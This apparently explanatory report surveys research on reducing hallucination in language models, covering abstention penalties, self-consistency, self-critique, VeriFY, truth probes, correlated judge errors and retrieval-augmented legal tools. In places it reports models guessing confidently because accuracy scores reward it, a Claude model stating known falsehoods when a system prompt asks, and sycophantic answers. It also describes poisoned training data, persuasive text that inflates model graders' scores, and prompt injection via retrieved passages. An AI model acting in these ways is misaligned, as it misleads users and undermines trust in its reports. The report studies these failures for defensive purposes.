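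Their remedy, self-distillation, first trains the model for one pass on known facts and saves a copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty when the model's token probabilities move away from the copy's. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. For developers who don't want the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones.

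They also tested three explanations by fine-tuning the model on invented facts about made-up places, some with realistic names and others with random codes. If fine-tuning simply taught the model to answer without grounds, both kinds should have done similar harm. If the model was running out of room to store facts, the number of facts should have mattered most. But realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while even a million random codes did almost none. This supports the third explanation, that new facts overwrite old ones stored in similar ways.

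Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Self-distillation preserves what the model already knew, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain on questions it could never answer.

### The price of a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without fixed labels. The developer needs questions with reference answers, and a grader, which may be an outside check, to sort each reply. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is better than the zero for abstaining when p > L(1 − p), which rearranges to

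p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

During training, the model tries each question several times. If its answers are wrong too often for the chosen penalty, abstaining scores better on average and becomes more probable. Answering becomes more probable if its answers are usually right. The boundary between answering and abstaining can therefore move as the model learns, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it stays where the developer put it. If the penalty is large, a model that is wrong on most questions can learn to abstain on all of them and stop producing the correct answers that training would reward.

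When L = 0, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave very little. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores, so the scores can encourage guessing even when nobody trains on the benchmarks directly.

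Tests of two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score alone can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran it once in its standard form and once with an instruction that only correct answers would count and that the model should make its best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
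| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the standard form of the test, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer an extra 61.7% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. This shows that it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Still, GPT-5-mini was right on just 43% of the questions it answered without the instruction. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would have scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always abstains.

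### Telling the model the price

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a stated penalty changes how models behave and which methods look worth using. They gave SimpleQA to four models at or near the frontier in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results without a stated penalty, before and after this consistency step. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

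| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The consistency step removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced accuracy for all four, so a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would reject it.

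In the second part, each question stated its scoring rule, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. The prompt expressed the penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became 75% credit. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. Simply stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The consistency step now improved every model's score at every penalty. For a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, Kalai and colleagues changed the step to pick the better of the two answers.

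The models were still overconfident. Without the consistency step, all four scored below zero at penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, although the prompt had made clear that answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At L = 9, fewer than 90% were right.

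This experiment involved prompting and scoring but no training. It supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage useful methods, but it doesn't show how well a model trained with a penalty would choose when to abstain. The stated penalty is also an artificial aid because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

### How often current models make things up

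Developers report hallucination tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gives results for a set of difficult factual questions. Without web search, the model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got 27.0% wrong, so it was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer. Its average score would be 0.33 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and −0.21 with a penalty of 3. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 41% and 39.2% of all the questions correctly.

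Newer models don't always hallucinate less. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering questions without search. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, so its accuracy is higher, but its score for correct minus incorrect answers is slightly lower. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that hallucination has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5.

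Search changes what such a test measures. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues mentioned that some models came close to 100% on SimpleQA, far above the 37% to 71% that the four models later scored with default settings. Search probably explains much of the gap, though they didn't give the test conditions. A high score with search also depends on what the search finds. In *The Synthetic Web*, GPT-5's accuracy fell steeply under adversarial conditions.

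Even without search, error rates depend on the test conditions. In OpenAI's run of SimpleQA, GPT-5's small reasoning model abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while in the later experiment GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% and got 21% wrong. Anthropic's set includes questions written to be difficult. None of these percentages is an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use.

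### New topics, languages, lengths and dates

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the effects of fine-tuning carry over to new kinds of question. They held back seven types of fact that never appeared in the training set. The straight-line fit for these was

accuracy (%) = 36.2 + 3.2k − 3.0u

The benefit of familiar facts and the harm of new ones both carried over, but they were less than half as strong. Kaplan and colleagues changed the training data instead, using 15,000 general instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation reduced this loss to 1.7 points. An automatic comparison also rated the self-distilled model's answers slightly higher. These results are encouraging because the team kept the settings from the first experiment.

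A change of language can make abstention easier or harder. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can always abstain from a question in Māori, but a model with some knowledge has to determine whether it has enough to answer. By this reasoning, trained abstention should be least reliable in languages that a model has only partly learned. Models can also carry knowledge over into a language where it doesn't belong, and a rater who reads only English answers would miss this. Lamba and colleagues cite research in which models prompted in Arabic suggested ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where a local food, drink or name would have fitted better.

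Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a model is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At a penalty of 3, the model should make all ten claims if each is scored separately, but it should abstain or say less if one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. Training on one-line answers doesn't teach a model which of these scoring rules applies to a page of text.

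Facts that change after training are even harder to handle. A model may have learned the name of a country's prime minister from thousands of documents and be rightly confident in it, but its weights stay the same when an election brings in someone new. Abstention training can teach the model to be cautious about the kinds of facts that tend to change. It still needs a newer source to find out that a particular fact has changed.

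Small changes of wording are a milder kind of shift. Kelly and colleagues measured their effect on current models with a benchmark of 136 families of four closely related tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would be right all 16 times if it tried each task in a family four times. This stricter measure averaged 86% for the same five models.

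These tests measure perception and simple reasoning without tools, not honesty about facts, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure. The pattern of failures still matters for anyone who hopes to train errors away one at a time, because a model that failed one task in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if failures within a family had been independent. A correct answer to one version is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer the next one correctly.

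The models also seldom abstained when they were wrong. A model serving as judge found that they declined to commit to anything definite in only 4% of wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases the judge examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers, so these figures don't establish whether an expression of doubt is a useful warning of error or a habit of style.

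### False premises, insistence and poisoned data

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle with a key detail changed. The tasks were deliberately simple, and Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so this isn't the rate at which users could mislead a model. Still, the best-trained models of late 2026 could miss a changed detail that most people would notice.

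Instructions can undo trained caution too. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, it almost stopped abstaining, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Guessing was the right response to the stated scoring rule, but someone who saw only the output would get a wrong answer about three times out of four from a model known for abstaining. Anthropic found a related weakness in how Claude Mythos 5.1 responds to system prompts, the standing instructions from whoever deploys a model. When a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows to be false, and it judges the falsehood to be low in harm, it complies more often than other recent Claude models. Knowing that a claim is false doesn't prevent this, because the model's training also rewards following instructions. Anthropic does report that Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear, than Sonnet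 4.6.

An adversary who can add to the training data has more lasting influence. They might control some web pages in the pretraining text, some examples in a fine-tuning set, or some of the raters' choices. Each method described above relies on such data to define what is correct, and none can detect false labels. If the reference text used for a factuality ranking is wrong, training will make the model more likely to produce the wrong claim.

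Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that planted falsehoods could also cause errors about other facts, although they weren't studying attacks. After their model learned that an invented city was in Greece, it made errors about real cities, including Milan. Checking only the facts in the added examples would miss those errors. A model is slow to fit facts that are new to it, so early stopping would keep out many planted falsehoods, but it would also keep out new truths. Self-distillation keeps the model close to an earlier copy, so it helps only if that copy is sound.

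A developer who discovers the false data can remove it and retrain the model. Until then, the model repeats the error to everyone, and users can't detect it from the model's confidence, because the same training produced both the error and the confidence.

### When there is nothing to look up

The best argument for training is that it works where no outside standard exists. No registry lists the birthdays of most private individuals, and many questions about people, local events or unrecorded conversations can't be checked against any document. An external check can't test answers to such questions, so it can only reject them all, including the correct ones. A model that has learned to estimate its own uncertainty can answer some of these questions and abstain on the rest, with no database to maintain.

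Training a model not to make things up requires it to be less confident when it is wrong, which is a weaker requirement than knowing the answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. The results for GPT-5-mini are good evidence that a model can partly meet this requirement, since about 91% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were wrong. The other 9% were right, so declining to guess also withheld some correct answers from the user.

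Training can also reduce the errors that a check misses. In the earlier example, 20 errors reached the user because the check could not test them. GPT-5-mini made 73% fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA. If abstention training reduced errors by that proportion everywhere, about five of the 20 would remain.

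## When the model checks its own answers

A developer without a document or registry to check against can still test an answer before a user sees it. They can ask the model the same question again, ask it to criticise its answer, read its activations, or have a second model judge the answer from memory. None of these checks compares the answer with ground truth, so their value depends on how often they fail on the same questions the model gets wrong.

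### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly, and the system accepts an answer only if a second run agrees with it. This check misses every wrong answer that the second run repeats. If the second run repeats 10% of wrong answers, the system accepts wrong answers to 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all questions. If it repeats 70% of them, that figure rises to 14%.

Some correct answers also fail to recur. The table assumes that 90% of them do recur.

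| Wrong answers that recur | Accepted errors | Answers refused | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 26% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 14% | 14% | 16.3% |

In the second row, more than half of the refused answers were correct, and the error rate among accepted answers fell only from 20% to 16.3%.

How much extra runs help depends on whether the same wrong answers keep recurring. If 20% of outputs are wrong and each wrong answer has a 70% chance of recurring on each run, about 17% of the wrong answers recur in all of five further runs, so 3.4% of outputs are accepted errors. But if 70% of the wrong answers always recur and the others never do, 14% of outputs are accepted errors however many runs the developer adds.

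Real recurrence rates vary a lot between models, as Kalai and colleagues' consistency step showed. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

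Many of these errors were the kind that always recurs. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though each wrote their own prompts. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so 28% is probably too high. Part of the agreement also came from GPT-4.1's tendency to choose certain option letters. When Ding shuffled the options, its majority answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of questions. In a smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

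Agreement between answers is more useful for deciding how much computing to use. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples, with no increase in errors.

### Asking the model to revise

Self-critique lets a model try to repair an answer as well as reject it, but Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that it often did more harm than good. On a sample of GSM8K school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of critique and revision, and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the revision as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could therefore repair some of its errors but couldn't reliably identify which answers were wrong.

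Debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers, did worse than a majority vote when GPT-3.5 was tested on GSM8K. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% and the majority vote reached 88.2%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that helps explain why revision can hurt an accurate model:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

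Revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than a/(1 − a) times the harm rate (the share of correct answers it spoils), where a is the initial accuracy. At 50% initial accuracy, the recovery rate only has to be higher than the harm rate, but at GPT-4's 95.5%, it has to be more than about 21 times as high.

Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights. Always accepting a model's revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Revision made 19.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct GSM8K answers wrong, but the model's accuracy still rose 25.5 points because so few of its original answers were correct. A learned rule for choosing which answers to revise helped in some tests but lost large gains in others.

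How much revision helps also depends on the type of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed an average of about 66% of errors across five models and made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, where the model has no conditions to check its answer against, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%.

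### What changed after 2023

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. Later researchers focused on fine-tuning and trained models specifically to judge answers.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with a model that tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them. They had trained the verifier to match mathematicians' scores for sample proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They also trained a second checker to test whether the flaws the verifier reported were real.

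They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof is fatally flawed, the model still earns 0.24 when its self-assessment describes the flaw accurately, but it earns zero when the self-assessment rates the proof as complete. With many rounds of proving and checking, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

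Training a model only to solve problems doesn't reliably make it better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. They then measured how accurately each could judge another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
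|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The largest model learned to judge almost as well from solving problems as from judging, so the difference may shrink as models get larger. Models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text.

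These results are compatible with the 2023 finding. Huang and colleagues tested models that had not been trained for this task, and revision helped only when the researchers supplied the correct answers. Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues supplied expert scores or reference answers during training, so the model could apply what it had learned to problems without labels. The standard for checking answers is then stored in the model's weights, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other things the model has learned.

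### VeriFY: learning to notice inconsistency

*Do I Really Know?* describes a way to train the same kind of self-checking for facts. The method, VeriFY (February 2026), fine-tunes a model on verification traces, which are worked examples of checking an answer. The researchers build each trace in five stages:

1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A larger model writes a verification question about the same fact, for example by rephrasing the original.
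3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. The trace ends with the answer if they do and with an abstention if they don't.

After training, the model writes all the stages itself before it replies. In one trace, the question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower. It then asks itself which leader held office in the year the strip began, answers Truman, and revises its original answer to match. Truman is correct, but the model still abstains, because VeriFY trains it to treat a disagreement between its answers as a sign that it doesn't know.

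The researchers keep a trace only if the first answer was right and the revised one agrees with it, or the first was wrong and the revised one disagrees. This filtering requires reference answers, so VeriFY relies on ground truth during training. It also discards every trace in which a wrong answer survives the check, so the model gets no examples of how to catch the recurring errors that caused the failure in the worked example.

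Ordinary fine-tuning on the *Peanuts* trace would also teach the model to answer "Eisenhower". VeriFY avoids this by masking the hallucinated stages, which means leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ ln P(token | all earlier text)

The sum covers only tokens in stages without a hallucinated answer. The wrong answer stays in the earlier text, so the model learns how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out of the sum every token up to the end of the last hallucinated stage. The better of the two versions raised the combined score described below by 0.5 to 3.5 points across eight models, compared with no masking.

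The evaluation measures what a method loses as well as what it prevents. Let C be the number of correct answers, X the number of wrong ones, and R⁻ the number of questions that the original model answered correctly but the new one declines. Then

precision = C/(C + X) and recall = C/(C + R⁻)

The combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Recall counts every correct answer from the original model as knowledge, including lucky guesses, so it can penalise a sensible abstention.

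The table gives results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions. The abstention fine-tuning here treats a question as unknown if the model got it wrong on a single try. The self-consistency method samples extra answers and abstains unless at least half of them support the first.

| | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 77.8% | – | – |
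| Abstention fine-tuning | 64.3% | 6.9% | 90.3% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 90.4% |
| VeriFY, without span masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 88.4% | 93.9% | 91.1% |

VeriFY has the best F1, but F1 doesn't account for how harmful a wrong answer is. Per 100 questions, VeriFY gives 10 more correct answers than abstention fine-tuning, but also 2.8 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, VeriFY is the better choice only if a wrong answer loses less than about 3.6 points.

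On three question sets not used in training, VeriFY's F1 was 66.1%, 73.9% and 69.9%, 0.5 to 2.1 points above self-consistency. Abstention fine-tuning scored much lower on all three. VeriFY's precision fell, to 56.0% on the hardest set, so 44% of the answers it gave there were wrong. Its main advantage over self-consistency is that it needs only one run, though a longer one.

The learned caution doesn't carry over between model families. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Gemma-2-9B, it abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, compared with nearly 30% after training on its own traces.

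### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates a true statement. The developer fits the weights using statements already labelled true or false. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

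Probes are attractive because a model's activations may mark a statement as false even as the model writes it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement, including facts, logical inferences and claims about fictional worlds. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the others, but they scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to match what a user believed. A probe trained on every kind of example, including these, did well on all of them, so the activations did contain the information. However, a developer would need examples of the failure in advance to find it.

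Fine-tuning seems to make this failure harder to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on such answers in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Some detectors learn the wrong cue. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a benchmark in which 86% of the answers to one type of task contained hallucinations, compared with about half for the other types. A rule that flagged every answer of that type scored 0.71, close to a leading detector's 0.73. When they trained several detectors on this benchmark and tested them on another, most scored close to 0.5.

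Geometry partly explains why a probe trained on one task can fail on another. A linear probe measures position along one direction in a model's activation space, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly find very different directions. Probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions.

More recent results are better for some tasks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reads the activations of a separate model as it processes the text, so it also works when the weights of the model being checked are secret. Its probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on a new set of question-answering data and did less well on dialogue and summaries. Even a probe that ranks answers well needs a threshold for rejecting them, and a threshold set on the old data may reject too many or too few of the new answers.

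### Bringing in a second model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how well one can check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

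Shared training data is a likely reason that different models make the same mistakes. Companies train on many of the same public web pages, so a mistake repeated across those pages can end up in all their models, and if a fact is missing from the pages, all the models have to guess. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests shared training data, similar fine-tuning and similar network designs as explanations. Those correlations overstate the problem, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

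For true-or-false claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. To reach the 14% of the earlier example, the correlation would have to be 0.625. (The 2% in that example is below 4% because an open question has many wrong answers, so two wrong runs can still disagree.)

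In tests of 15 models, with one type of probe reading each model's verdict, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. By the formula, halving both models' error rates from 20% to 10% at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce that share from 9.8% to 4.2%. Using a more accurate checker can therefore help more than using one from a different family. Reading activations instead of text also helped by improving accuracy, though the errors stayed just as correlated.

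Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without any labels, that models share some errors. They asked models about each claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. The method can't detect shared errors when the models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. A trained detector for shared errors scored 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

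Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 for this panel. At the same average correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

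A judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges using 541,000 judgments and found that some moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked again often had a strong bias towards answers in a particular position. Fine-tuning judges doesn't remove the problem. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that every judge they tested did somewhat worse on questions it hadn't seen in training.

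The writer of an answer can also influence the judge through wording. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judges tended to score wrong mathematical solutions higher when the text included persuasive language. GPT-4o was the least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. This happens because a model judge reads the argument and the rhetoric as one text.

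## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

A model that checks its own answer, or judges another model's answer from memory, can draw only on what training stored in its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives it relevant documents. When a user asks what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system looks the case up in a legal database and puts the record in the prompt, so the model can copy the year instead of recalling it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to working with an open book instead of a closed one, and also found that three legal research tools built on RAG hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of test questions.

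### From the index to the citation

RAG replaces P(answer | question) with P(answer | question, passages). Good passages can make the right answer much more probable, but the model may still not follow them. A RAG system contains an external check only if a later step tests each claim in the answer against its source and withholds those that fail.

The index is the collection of documents that the system searches. Someone has to choose its documents and keep them up to date, and a missing or outdated document affects every answer that depends on it. Only people with permission to add or edit documents can plant a false one in a private database, but anyone who can publish a page can plant one on the open web.

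Many systems rewrite the user's question as a search query. The rewritten query can lose a condition, such as which state's law applies, or keep a false premise from the question. The user's wording may also come from an adversary. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) study topics on which little reliable text exists. They describe how disinformers urge people to look up particular terms for themselves, expecting the search to find mostly the disinformers' own pages.

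The system then ranks the passages. Many systems turn the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) q and d, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and rank the passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Retrieval can return a passage that resembles the query but isn't relevant to it. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. They suspect the match came from the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in a short court order.

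Publishers can also write pages to rank well in AI search, which doesn't use the same sources as ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model on 11,500 queries. On average, less than a fifth of the sources returned by any two of them appeared in both. Ordinary search was also more likely to return popular websites and those of governments and educational institutions.

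The developer decides how many of the top-ranked passages go into the prompt. Too few may leave out the exception to a rule, and irrelevant ones can distract the model. An adversary whose text is included can use it for prompt injection, which is most dangerous when the model can act on the user's behalf.

When writing an answer, the model combines the retrieved passages with what it has memorised. Magesh and colleagues warn that it may stick to a general legal rule common in its training data, even when the retrieved passage gives an exception. This error can happen without an adversary, and a perfect search engine wouldn't prevent it.

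Citations can also mislead by omission. Westlaw's research tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and omits cases marked as overruled. If so, a lawyer has no link to follow for the claims most likely to be wrong.

### Testing each claim against its source

Claim-by-claim verification checks an answer against the retrieved documents. A program, often another language model, splits the answer into statements that can each be true or false. For each statement, it takes the cited passage or searches for a relevant one, then tests whether the passage supports the statement. The system can then delete unsupported statements, flag them or send them back for revision.

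Lexis+ AI's answer about Judge Wilgarten implies that *Luther v. Locke* exists, that Wilgarten wrote the opinion, and that the opinion is notable. The case does exist, so a test that only looked up citations would accept the answer. Comparing the answer with the opinion would show that Judge Brinkema was the actual author. Whether the opinion is notable can't be judged from its text alone. The checker would need a record of later citations, which contains only one from outside the case's own history.

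The tester also makes mistakes. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several testers perform a closely related task, judging whether a set of passages contains enough information to answer a question. It compared their judgments with human labels for 115 deliberately difficult examples. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Tester | Inadequate passages accepted | Adequate passages rejected |
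|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example | 4 of 53 (8%) | 4 of 62 (6%) |
| FLAMe, a smaller grading model | 10 of 53 (19%) | 4 of 62 (6%) |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 3 of 53 (6%) | 17 of 62 (27%) |
| Search for the reference answer in the text | 7 of 53 (13%) | 15 of 62 (24%) |

TRUE-NLI is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. It comes closest to claim verification because it tests whether the passages support a particular answer, here the benchmark's reference answer. Some of its 17 rejections may be right by that standard, since the reference answer can differ from the one in the passages. The sample is also small, so Gemini's true rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%.

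Suppose a claim tester with Gemini's error rates checked 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. It would accept about 8 of the false claims and reject about 58 of the correct ones, so about 0.9% of accepted claims would be false, compared with 10% before checking. But if false rejections were independent, about half of all fully correct answers with ten claims would have at least one claim rejected.

A supported claim can still be false, because the tester compares it only with the passage. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited another case that described *Casey* and that no court had overturned. A tester that read only this case could well find the claim supported. This is a specification gap, because the lawyer needs the current law and the check tests only for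 support.

### Legal research tools under test

Before the study by Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so nobody could accuse them of choosing ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

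They ran the questions through three commercial products in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
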